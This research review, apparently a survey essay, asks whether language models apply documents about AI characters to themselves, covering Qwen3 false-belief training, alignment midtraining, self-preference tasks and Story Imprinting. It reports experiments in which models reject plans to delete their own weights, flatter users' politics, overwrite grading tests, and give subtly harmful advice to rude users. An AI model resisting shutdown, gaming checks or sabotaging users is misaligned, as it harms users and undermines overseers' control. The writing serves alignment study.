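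The model was also less likely to repeat claims that could hurt someone. For example, documents reported that Qwen3 thinks the toxic compound nickel carbonyl forms only at industrial temperatures, although it can form at room temperature. Under the Qwen and long prompts, the model repeated this claim less than the harmless ones. It rarely repeated false claims about diethyl ether or hydrofluoric acid, and the roleplay prompt was the only one under which it described eating laundry capsules as safe.

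This doesn't fit well with the idea of a neutral predictor, which should reproduce a dangerous mistake as readily as a harmless one. The researchers suggest that the predictor may have values of its own, like an actor who refuses some lines. A commenter proposed that the network predicts the character's words while a second process, learned in post-training, blocks statements it recognises as false. The commenter recommended testing traits that can't be true or false, such as favourite colours. One of the study's experiments comes close to this. After training on documents reporting that Qwen uses the name "Thorne" very often, the model did so only when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

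### What the five prompts can separate

The Qwen and Claude prompts differ only in the names of the model and its maker. Both describe a helpful assistant, so transfer by resemblance can't explain why the model makes more mistakes under one prompt than the other. A general leak from the documents can't explain it either, because it should affect both prompts equally, as seems to have happened with the Great Wall.

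The result without a system prompt tests self-identification more directly. Qwen3-32B presumably learned in post-training that it is Qwen. If it applied the documents to itself, it should have made Qwen3's mistakes without being given a name, but it seldom did.

However, false beliefs are an odd choice for testing self-identification. A model that reasons "Qwen3 is wrong about lipoic acid, and I am Qwen3" should correct its mistake, as a person usually would after learning of it from a reliable source. A model that took the documents to be about another chatbot would give the same correct answer. The researchers' sample questions include a better test: "What factual errors do you make about metalloenzyme chemistry?" Scoring such questions separately, with no system prompt, would show whether the model regards the mistake as its own.

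Documents about habits avoid most of this difficulty, because a description of a habit doesn't contain a correction. In another experiment, the documents described Qwen as refusing innocent questions about China. The model refused such questions more often when the prompt identified it as Qwen. For example, it refused to suggest gifts for a funeral in Beijing under the Qwen prompt, but recommended snacks, tea and flowers under the Claude prompt.

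The researchers also repeated the reward hacking experiment with documents about Qwen, adding the variation in name that the original lacked. They measured how often the model agreed with users' political views to please them. Under the Qwen prompt, the model did this more often after training on documents that described Qwen as especially prone to reward hacking, and less often after training on documents that described the opposite. Under the Claude prompt, the two sets of documents led to about the same rate. But the rates were also similar with no system prompt and with the long prompt, which is all about Qwen, so the researchers don't consider this strong support for the predictor hypothesis.

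The long prompt repeats the name "Qwen" about 30 times, yet under it the model refused questions about recent events only slightly more often than under the short Qwen prompt, and the documents didn't change its political flattery at all. The number of mentions evidently doesn't determine the size of the effect. The strongest effects came from the roleplay prompt, in which the model is explicitly asked to predict Qwen3's behaviour, as we would expect if the model were predicting a third party.

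None of the five prompts mentions Qwen3 while giving the model another identity, so the study can't fully separate name association from third-party prediction. A sixth prompt could read "You are Claude. The user normally uses Qwen3." If the name alone is enough to cause Qwen3's mistakes, the model should make them under this prompt. That seems unlikely given one sample answer under the Claude prompt, in which the model correctly explained that nickel carbonyl can form at room temperature and attributed the error to certain versions of Qwen.

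The test about recent events required more reasoning. The researchers taught the model that Qwen3's training data ends in October 2024, what such a cutoff means, and some later facts, such as Mark Carney's victory in the 2025 Canadian election. A model that was predicting Qwen3 carefully would refuse to say who won, because the election came after Qwen3's cutoff. Refusals ranged from 0% with no system prompt to 17% under the roleplay prompt. Before the model learned the facts, it had refused 36 to 56% of the time, so once it had learned an answer, it usually gave that answer regardless of which identity it was supposed to have. The 6% refusal rate under the long prompt is hard to interpret because that prompt gives a different cutoff, January 2025, and tells Qwen to acknowledge the limitation.

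If the network is predicting a character, that character usually has all of the network's knowledge. This makes the predictor hypothesis harder to test, because the two hypotheses differ only where the character's knowledge or values differ from the network's.

The researchers also put up to 30,000 tokens of the lipoic acid documents in the user's first message instead of training on them. The model accepted that Qwen3 makes the mistake but did not make it under any of the system prompts. This is surprising under either name association or third-party prediction, because the prompt contained both the name and the claim. The researchers guess that safety training teaches models not to pick up strange behaviour from a conversation. They also admit that it is unnatural for a user to send a pile of documents and then ask a closely related question. Documents about habits could still change the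 model's behaviour when placed in the prompt, but in the refusal experiment the Claude prompt scored higher than the Qwen prompt.

### Playing Qwen3 on request

The most serious objection to these results is that "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction. Developers often train chat models to play the role that a system prompt describes. The researchers quote Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which lets a business present Claude as "Aria from TechCorp". If Alibaba trained Qwen3 in a similar way, the model might make Qwen3's mistakes because it takes the prompt as a request to behave like Qwen3. The researchers consider this very plausible. The objection also applies to experiments that give a model a false identity in the system prompt and then test whether it favours itself.

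They propose context distillation as a remedy. They would give the model an identity in a system prompt, ask it questions about itself, and finetune it on its answers with the system prompt removed. They would then test it without a system prompt, so it would have no instruction to follow. More mistakes would suggest that the model's belief about who it is had caused the effect, and fewer would suggest that it had been role-playing. The test would be more informative with an identity that the model doesn't already have. Qwen3-32B presumably already thinks of itself as Qwen, and without a system prompt it seldom made Qwen3's mistakes.

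The researchers call their overall result negative because they had thought it plausible that the model would adopt the false beliefs much more strongly. The model learned that Qwen3 held these beliefs, but it acted on them only some of the time, and less when they were harmful. Written reasoning also weakened the effect. The false belief appeared under the Qwen prompts by training step 500 without written reasoning, but the model needed more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score when it reasoned in writing.

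They conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves like a predictor to some extent but that "just Qwen3" is mostly a good description of it. This conclusion does not support self-identification. The just-persona hypothesis denies that there is a predictor with beliefs separate from the character's, and a model that never applied any document about Qwen3 to itself would also fit that hypothesis.

### Removing the AI from the documents

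Researchers can also change whom the documents describe while keeping their theme. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on two sets of 5,400 documents about welfare. The template for one set claimed that empathy for non-human beings arises naturally in AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. The template for the other set described the benefits of approaches that prioritise welfare, and the researchers discarded any document that mentioned AI or machine learning.

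Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the models further to behave as assistants, then tested them on 26 questions in which animals have something at stake. Some questions, such as how to plan spraying a cornfield, don't mention animal welfare. Models trained on the documents about AI showed noticeably more concern for animals.

The researchers' sample questions about animals don't mention AI, so it is hard to see how name association could explain the difference. They also tried a system prompt describing the model as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, which closely matches the wording of the documents. If shared wording were responsible, this prompt should have produced a large increase, but the increase was small and not statistically significant.

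The remaining explanations are hard to separate when the documents are about AI assistants in general. In the Pangolin experiments, third-party prediction requires a prompt that calls for Pangolin's reply, but here every chat prompt calls for an AI assistant's reply. The network could be predicting what an AI assistant would say, the Assistant could take itself to be one of the AIs in the documents, or the Assistant could pick up the trait because it resembles them. All three would lead to more concern for animals.

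The two sets also differ in ways other than the presence of AI. In the first template, AI systems "consistently recommend welfare-conscious approaches", which is very close to what the test measures, whereas nobody in the second template recommends anything. A fairer comparison would have human advisers, such as vets or town planners, develop the same empathy and make the same recommendations.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh took the reversal curse into account by writing documents that start with the AI assistant and go on to compassion.

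The effect of such documents faded with further training. In a related experiment with the chat version of Llama, a model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 76.8%, while one trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content scored 40.4%. After training on 5,000 unrelated chat examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, respectively. The initial gap can't be attributed to format alone, because the model trained on documents had seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

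### How far the effect reaches

Tice and colleagues found a more durable effect. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs making up about 1% of the text. They then gave the models descriptions of situations in which an AI could misbehave, each with two actions to choose from. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved ones reduced it to 9%.

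Part of this could be recall, because the researchers had written roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every test question. They therefore added a second set of questions, taken from textbooks, for which they wrote no documents. On these, the documents about good AIs reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about bad AIs had no effect. The harmful influence seems to have been limited to situations the documents covered, while the beneficial influence extended beyond them.

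The benefit also persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. A difference remained without any system prompt, so the effect did not require the label "AI assistant" in the system prompt. But the questions often make the role clear, for instance by asking "you" to design the model that will succeed you.

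One of their smaller experiments comes close to varying the name. The researchers added 28,872 stories about a virtuous character called a "special token", then prompted the model with "You are a special token". The model chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, which they take as some evidence that documents can shape characters other than the AI assistant. But they had also removed most discussion of AI from this model's training data. In their main experiment, that removal alone had reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, so the improvement may have little to do with the stories. A better comparison would also test the same model with "You are an AI assistant". If the stories helped only under the matching label, transfer by resemblance would be unlikely, but name association and third-party prediction would both remain possible explanations.

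In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported results from a model similar in size to o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training and no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. In conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third model. The model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs on one benchmark, but worse in a scenario that gave it an incentive to blackmail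 someone. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

If these models had recognised themselves in the documents, reading about bad AIs should have made them behave worse in conversations too. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made the subject of alignment more prominent for the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour from later training. On this account, the topic matters, but it makes little difference which AI the documents describe or whether it behaves well. None of the four explanations predicts this. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and that the documents may have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested.

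Hu and colleagues also found that realistic post-training weakened the effects of their documents. It removed the increase in the most serious form of cheating, in which a model overwrites the test that grades its code, but some smaller changes in reward hacking and flattery remained. Documents can also have a lasting influence that isn't visible in behaviour. In one experiment, models trained on documents and then on ordinary chat showed very little focus on reward. When the researchers then trained them in an environment that encouraged reward hacking, the models trained on documents about Claude's reward hacking became substantially more focused on reward than the others.

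Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use this kind of influence deliberately. They train a model on documents that discuss the specification of its intended behaviour, then finetune it on examples. Two models with identical finetuning can adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Each model seems to recognise the specification as its own and use it to interpret the examples. One could test this by training a model on documents that attribute the same specification to a rival company's model. If the later finetuning still produced the same values, the effect would not depend on the model thinking that the specification was about itself.

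### Writing in the first person

If the main obstacle is that a model doesn't know the documents are about it, writing them in the first person might remove that obstacle. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set. In each comment, an assistant with a fixed set of values reflects on the text so far, speaking as "I". A special marker comes before each comment and, later, before the assistant's replies in chats. Models trained this way from the start followed the intended values more closely than models trained without the comments.

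In a smaller version of the experiment, rewriting the comments in the third person removed most of this benefit. Scores on a test of the intended values fell almost to the level of a model with no comments. Self-identification would explain this, because a model that reads "I value honesty" doesn't have to work out who values honesty. But a first-person comment also demonstrates how the assistant talks and reasons, while a third-person comment is closer to a description. The result may show only that demonstrations are more effective than descriptions.

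The marker works rather like a name, since it connects the character in pretraining with the assistant in chats. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how much their results depended on it. Replacing the marker with a standard chat format in post-training made little difference. When they replaced it only at test time, the models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests, but their values hardly changed.

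The content of post-training mattered more. After identical pretraining, the models made better choices in moral dilemmas only when the post-training replies expressed the same character as the comments, and not when the replies were ordinary. Minder and colleagues call the necessary connection "persona binding". It depends largely on a similar voice and values and little on a shared label, which fits transfer by resemblance, as in *Story Imprinting*, better than name association.

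In another experiment, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the document setting out the assistant's values. When asked a question to which the article was relevant, the finished model still cited it about 21% as often as a model trained on all the examples. It had learned about the article only from the comments in pretraining, but cited it as the assistant in an ordinary chat. A model trained without the comments never cited the article, but its training had never mentioned it. A stricter comparison would use a model trained on text that presented the article as part of somebody else's principles. If that model cited the article just as often, the relevant topic would be enough to prompt the citations, and they would not show that the assistant had taken on the character from pretraining.

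## Changing the identity a model claims

A more direct test of self-identification is to give a model a different identity and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers have tried this by writing an identity into the prompt, by training models on statements about what they are, and by training them to talk like another model or a person. Each method can change something besides the model's identity. A prompt can work as an instruction, and training on replies can change a model's style.

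### Sorting words between two names

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* uses a word-association task. A model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words, and writes one of the names after each word. In one version, half the words are good ("love", "peace") and half are bad ("war", "failure"), to measure whether the model links a name with "good". In the other, half refer to oneself ("I", "mine") and half to others ("they", "theirs"), to measure whether the model links the name with "me". A score of 50% means no preference.

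On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired its own name with the good words and Gemini's with the bad ones 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt, it did so 53% of the time. GPT-4o had no firm identity there. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. They could therefore assign it an identity with a single line, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI".

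The table shows how often each model sorted the words in favour of its real name, over 240 runs per condition. The effect size, d, is the average distance from an even split divided by the variation between runs.

| Model | Identity in the prompt | Real name with "me" | Real name with "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT (true) | 98% (d = 3.9) | 94% (d = 2.1) |
| GPT-4o | Gemini (false) | 6% (d = −2.0) | 0.2% (d = −37.5) |
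| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini (true) | 81% (d = 1.1) | 99% (d = 7.1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ChatGPT (false) | 44% (d = −0.2) | 56% (d = 0.1) |

The assigned identity changed how strongly each model linked its name with "me" and with "good". For the good words, the difference between the true and false prompts was d = 6.3 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for Gemini. The figure of −37.5 is so extreme because GPT-4o's answers hardly varied, so the percentages are more informative. Gemini linked its name with "good" more strongly than GPT-4o did, but with "me" less strongly, so the identity may not affect the preference only through the link with "me".

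The reputation of the real names can't explain the result. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Kingo, a fictional model, GPT-4o favoured Kingo over GPT 99.9% of the time.

The researchers also tested denials such as "You are not ChatGPT". If the name alone mattered, these should have worked as well as "You are ChatGPT", but they didn't. With two of the three wordings, GPT-4o favoured its own name 42% and 44% of the time after a denial that it was ChatGPT, and 77% and 82% after a denial that it was Gemini. With the third wording, the order reversed, with 50% after the ChatGPT denial and 38% after the Gemini denial, as if mentioning a name had made it slightly more attractive. Gemini still favoured its own name at least 77% of the time after a denial that it was Gemini. The researchers accept that both the name and the identity may have an effect, but the identity's effect is clearly larger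 for GPT-4o.

As with the system prompts in the Qwen3 study, a model may treat "You are ChatGPT" as an instruction to play a role. To test this, the researchers added that the model should be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's preference for its own name fell only from 94% to 84%, and Gemini's hardly changed. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the models weren't just playing a role, because the prompt still assigned the role of ChatGPT, and a model could predict that even a ChatGPT trying to be neutral would favour itself.

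*models differ in identity propensities* suggests a more direct comparison, using a system prompt that gives behavioural rules instead of describing an identity. Here, the rule could be to favour GPT. If a request for neutrality cancelled the effect of this rule but not the effect of "You are ChatGPT", the identity would have an effect that an ordinary instruction does not.

The assigned identity also affected advice. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the job candidate or product associated with the identity in the prompt, though the differences were small. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and dismissed Gemini, and 4.98 to one with the opposite opinions. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12.

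### Whether a link with "me" is self-identification

A model that believes "I am ChatGPT" should link "GPT" with "me". But a model can also make this link just by understanding the prompt, as a reader of *Moby-Dick* can match "Ishmael" with "I" without believing they are Ishmael. The word task shows that the model has understood the sentence "You are ChatGPT", but not how it uses that information.

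The link between Kingo and "good" goes further, but two associations could together produce it. The prompt links Kingo with "me", and the model may already link "me" with "good". The researchers found this second link when they replaced the names with pronouns and used no system prompt. GPT-4o sorted 99.9% of the words in favour of "me", and Gemini 78%. The researchers count this result as further evidence against role-playing because they had assigned no role. But a chat model plays the Assistant by default, and human writing could have taught it to associate "me" with good things. The researchers also think the link may come from pretraining.

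Whether the link between Kingo and "me" amounts to self-identification depends on its effects, as with Millikan's creatures and their special names. A model that identifies as Kingo should apply whatever it knows about Kingo to itself, including facts that are neither good nor bad. Researchers could train GPT-4o on documents saying that Kingo answers in rhyme and can read only short texts, then give it the Kingo identity. If the model linked Kingo with "me" but wrote prose and accepted a long report, the link would be only an association.

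Even if GPT-4o applied these facts, it might still be predicting what a character called Kingo would do. The word task has the same problem. To show this, researchers could ask a model with no assigned identity how ChatGPT would complete the list. If its answers matched those it gave when told "You are ChatGPT", the task couldn't distinguish self-identification from third-party prediction.

### Training in an answer to "What are you?"

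In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed models' identity through training rather than by giving them an identity to play in the prompt. They finetuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues in which the Assistant answers questions about what it is. Depending on the version, "I" refers to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running process and its current conversation, the family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. The Assistant also explains what counts as the same self and what would end it. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, so the Assistant never says that it would be bad for this self to end.

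They then asked the models to approve or reject plans that would end one of these things, such as deleting every copy of the current weights. They report that training made models more likely to reject the loss of whatever the models identified with, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. They describe these as increases over the untrained models, but the rates they list for individual models don't support that. The table shows averages of those rates.

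| What the plan would end | Rejected by untrained models | Rejected by models identifying with it | Rejected by models identifying with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the untrained models, resistance rose for weights, process and family, but not for goals or preferences. More consistently, training made each model protect what it identified with more than models with other identities protected it. The averages for the untrained models are also less reliable because one model, gpt-oss-120b, often refused to decide, and gave a decision in only 9 of 64 runs about deleting its weights.

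Word association could explain some of this, since a model trained on hundreds of answers about weights might object to any plan to delete them. Results from another scenario make that explanation less likely. In it, a plan would shut down the model, delete its weights and give its work either to an identical copy elsewhere or to an unrelated model. Models that identified with their weights approved the plan 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over, but only 18% when an unrelated model would. Models that identified with the running process approved it 11% and 5% of the time, respectively, as expected, because their process would end in both cases. The untrained models approved it 47% and 58% of the time.

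The models seem to have inferred from the definition whether they would survive, and a mere association between "weights" and "me" could not explain that. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", so it did not instruct them to adopt any of these identities either.

However, the models may have learned a view of AI identity in general. Hao and Ho asked some of them to configure a successor, either for themselves or for an unrelated system. The version of gpt-oss-120b that identified with its goal chose to preserve the existing goal 94% of the time for its own successor and 96% of the time for the other system's. A view about AIs in general would explain the similar rates, although models approved copying themselves more often than copying an unrelated system.

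The dialogues also had the Assistant itself say what "I" refers to, so the models never had to apply a description of another chatbot to themselves. Training a model on the same definitions as facts about Pangolin would test whether it can do this. Hao and Ho only asked the models about hypothetical choices and did not test whether a model would act to protect itself.

### Acquiring another model's name

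A model's claimed identity can also change when the training data doesn't mention identity. In a 2026 experiment, researchers collected GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions, removed examples that named a model or an AI company, and finetuned the OLMo-3-32B base model on 1,000 of the remaining examples. When asked who it was, the finetuned model identified as GPT in 70.5% of its answers.

Much of the finetuned model's tendency to identify as GPT had little to do with GPT-4o's answers. The base model already identified as GPT 25.6% of the time, and finetuning it on answers written by humans raised this to 45.5%. Using GPT-4o's answers instead of the human ones added another 25 points. The effect is clearer for Claude, because OLMo identified as Claude 2.8% of the time after training on the human answers and 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's.

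The researchers suggest that OLMo had learned from pretraining how Claude writes and that a speaker who writes this way calls itself Claude. To test the role of style, they had another model rewrite Claude's answers in caveman speech ("Brazil have Rio de Janeiro"). This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three chat models tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 points to 28, so the content of the answers may matter too.

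In this experiment, the style of the answers leads the model to claim the name, as when GPT-4o called itself Pangolin after a series of German answers. Self-identification would also require the name to affect the model's other behaviour. The researchers tested for this in a Qwen chat model that identified as Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers. They asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, and its positions did not become like Claude's. For example, it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, while Claude hedged every time.

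This suggests a shallow identity, but the model called itself Claude in fewer than half of its answers, and Qwen's own post-training may have fixed its positions on China. It would be more informative to compare the model's answers about China in conversations where it had just called itself Claude with its answers in conversations where it had called itself Qwen.

A teacher's behaviour can also pass to a student without any training on identity. In *Imprinting* (2026), student models learned from teachers' correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. Students of a teacher that accepted risks to people became more willing to accept such risks than students of a more cautious teacher. They evidently picked up the tendency from the answers, so a student that takes on both its teacher's name and behaviour may not have acquired the behaviour through the name.

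The name can even differ from that of the model that wrote the training text. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers used a system prompt to give a Qwen model the identity of GPT, then trained a Gemma model on Qwen's output with all identity names removed. With 100,000 examples, Gemma ranked GPT first among the possible identities. The researchers compared it with Gemma models trained on ordinary Qwen output, so Qwen's usual style can't explain the change. Perhaps the prompt made Qwen write slightly more like GPT.

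### First-person reactions

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed a model's apparent beliefs about itself without changing its name. They had GPT-4o write about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They finetuned ten models on each set, then used a questionnaire to test areas the training had not covered, such as how the models explained events. On average, each model chose replies expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 points more often than before.

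The training prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With no system prompt, or with "You are a helpful assistant" instead, 44 to 88% of the shift remained. The effect therefore did not require the original instruction, as it should have if the model had only learned to play that person.

A change in style is harder to rule out. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to give each reply to the request "Say something", the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the effect on the questionnaire apparently came from the model becoming more likely to produce certain kinds of sentence in any situation.

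The change also wasn't limited to the model's judgements about itself. Presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam still produced a shift of 16.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 when they were the model's own replies. Presenting them as entries in the model's own thought record produced only 13.8, so the word "I" can't explain why the model's own replies had a larger effect. Within each format, judgements about the model, Sam and a third person changed by similar amounts. Models trained on their own replies changed more in their judgements about themselves than about Sam, and models trained on Sam's thoughts showed the reverse, but these differences were only 2 to 4 points.

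A factual quiz provides the best evidence that the training changed more than style. Models trained to react as if they were incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both answered correctly when that option was absent. Only 4 of the 343 training reactions for this belief contained the phrase, so the models were probably not just repeating it. Wu and colleagues could test whether the belief is about the self by asking the models how Sam would answer the same questions. If the models predicted "I don't know" for Sam as often as they chose it themselves, the training would have lowered their estimate of people's abilities in general, not only of their own.

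## Traits adopted from characters with no shared name

In most of the experiments so far, a name, a label such as "AI" or the word "I" connected the training text with the model. The stories in *Story Imprinting* lack this connection because their characters are humans with varying names (in one set, drawn at random from a pool of 384). The Assistant still took on the characters' traits in both GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

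### Sabotage and spreadsheets

Each story is 500 to 1,000 words long and shows one person helping another with an everyday task, such as planning a trip. In some stories, the person asking for help insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. During training, a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with the whole story. The test is an ordinary conversation in which another model plays a user who wants advice and becomes rude partway through.

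After training on 6,000 stories, only 100 of them about sabotage, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

Some of that 16% may not be sabotage, because a model can also respond to an angry user by withdrawing a sensible warning. A second test therefore used insults unrelated to the advice. In one case, a user who once had a serious reaction to naproxen asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen. In this test, the model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never made the unsafe recommendation. A model trained on 2,000 made it 8.4% to 64.4% of the time after an insult, depending on the question. So the trait transfers, but the evidence that 100 stories are enough is weaker for GPT-4.1 than the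 first test suggests.

Preferences transferred too, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, the helper always gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints that the helper dislikes them. For example, the helper's fingers pause over the keyboard. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 66% when the narration hinted that the helper liked spreadsheets and 43% when it gave no hint. The same training also changed how often the model chose logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

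### Bees, crows and universities

To find out which characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers put two types in the same training set. In half of the 8,000 stories, the helper is polite and helpful, and talks about bees when someone says not to do something. In the other half, the helper is dismissive and talks about crows in the same situation. If a user says "don't make any edits" and the Assistant brings up bees, it probably got this habit from the helpful characters. Because one animal might be easier to learn than the other, the researchers also trained models with the animals swapped and averaged the results.

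The table shows how often the Assistant produced each character's tracer. In the university comparisons, the tracers were otters and octopuses, which the helper mentions when the other person is confused.

| Model | Characters compared | Tracer of the first | Tracer of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Helpful and dismissive | about 50% | about 10% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Polite helper and polite help-seeker | about 30% | about 20% |
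| GPT-4.1 | Elite and non-elite university | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6, lower learning rate | Elite and non-elite university | 44.7% | 13.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6, higher learning rate | Elite and non-elite university | 26.5% | 23.3% |

The university stories are the best controlled because the researchers wrote them with a blank for the university's name and filled it in last, so a story about someone from Yale could equally have been about someone from Wichita State. The name appears only on things like mugs and sweatshirts. In six comparisons on GPT-4.1, with different animals and amounts of narration, the elite characters always had more influence, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. The gap mostly disappeared in Kimi-K2.6 at the higher learning rate, the same rate that had produced the large gap between helpful and dismissive characters. The effect of a university therefore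 seems real but much less dependable than that of being helpful.

The researchers think that the Assistant may have more in common with elite graduates, for instance because it is an expert on many technical subjects. When asked where it would have gone to university, ChatGPT often answers "MIT". Alternatively, models might defer to people from prestigious places. That could explain another result, in which GPT-4.1 gave answers favouring future generations 54.8% of the time when the elite characters held that view, and 21.1% when they held the opposite one. But deference seems an unlikely reason for a model to start talking about otters, and Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of a source made little difference to whether a model adopted a claim.

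### Giving the Assistant a different character

The models had learned both tracers. The Assistant mostly produced the matching rival's tracer when a system prompt made it dismissive or sarcastic. Prompts that made it a saboteur or an equal partner had weaker effects and mainly suppressed the helpful character's tracer.

One rival character was sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. As system prompts gave the Assistant more of these features, it produced that character's tracer more often, and two features were enough to make that tracer the more common one. This happened even when a prompt asked for lists and French but forbade sarcasm, so the resemblance evidently doesn't have to be in temperament. A French sentence may work as a cue much as the name "Pangolin" does, so transfer by resemblance may differ less from name association than their definitions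 suggest.

The researchers also trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain text. They then used a prompt to introduce either a helpful AI assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant adopted more traits from the helpful characters in all five pairings tested. Fred adopted more from the sarcastic and dismissive characters, although he preferred the helpful character's tracer to those of the equal partner and the help-seeker.

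This replication rules out the explanation that the Assistant in the chat models came to like bees and crows because it had written thousands of stories about them. The base model had no Assistant and was not trained to write the stories on request. But the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

### Whether the models only matched words

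The researchers give several reasons to doubt that the models had learned only that certain words follow "don't". The insults and the harmful advice differ from story to story, and the tests covered new subjects. No character says they dislike spreadsheets, so the Assistant had no such sentence to copy. A rule about words alone should also have produced bees and crows about equally often, because the stories contained equal numbers of each.

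That last argument is weaker than it looks for helpful and dismissive characters, because the helpful ones speak politely, as the Assistant does, and a model could have learned to mention bees after "don't" in any polite conversation. But the Assistant also favoured the helpful character's tracer when the trigger was in the user's first message, before the Assistant had said anything. The helpers in the university stories also all speak alike, and the test conversations do not assign the Assistant a university.

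The researchers' explanation is still a kind of pattern matching, but on the network's internal state instead of on words. L(story) is that state just after the trigger in a story, and L(chat) is the state at the same point in a conversation. Training teaches the network that the tracer follows L(story), so the tracer also follows L(chat) to the extent that the two states are similar.

This account includes no measure of similarity, so it can't predict which resemblances will matter. For example, stories about AIs didn't transfer significantly better than stories about humans in preliminary experiments, even though an AI character presumably resembles the Assistant more than a human does.

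### Two claims that fail

These experiments show that the Assistant can adopt a trait from a character in its training text even when the two don't share a name. The names in the stories varied, and the test conversations didn't need to mention any of them.

The Assistant can also adopt a character's trait without believing it is that character. It still called itself an AI, and the stories were about many different people, so there was no single character for it to identify as.

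A weaker *de se* belief, about being a certain kind of character instead of a particular one, could still contribute. The Assistant might represent itself as a helpful adviser and apply what it has learned about helpful advisers. But the base model's behavior suggests that even this belief isn't required. Fred was only a character in a prompt, and the network could give him a crow habit by predicting what someone like him would say.

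Researchers could test whether facts transfer along with habits. They could add to the stories that every helpful character grew up in Lisbon and every dismissive one in Oslo, then ask the Assistant which city feels like home. If the Assistant talked about bees but showed no more attachment to Lisbon than before, this would support the view that it adopts habits from characters it resembles without changing its beliefs about its own history.

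Names can still matter, as in the Pangolin experiments, where different names brought out different behaviours.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues treat post-training examples as evidence about which of the characters learned in pretraining the Assistant is. If h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, and the example has the Assistant reply y to a prompt x, the update is

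P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h).

Training a model on a reply raises the probability of hypotheses about the speaker that made the reply likely. This explains why models trained to insert security flaws into code also start expressing a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and state that the United States has 38 states.

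Evidence from model internals gives this some support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits, extracted early in pretraining, can still change a model's behaviour after post-training.

*Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate this account, because third-person stories about humans give no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and a character who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't" is unlikely to come from pretraining. In the formula, x is a request for a story and y is the story. A kind Assistant and a sarcastic one could both write the same story, so P(y | x, h) is about the same for each, and training should hardly change which character the Assistant is.

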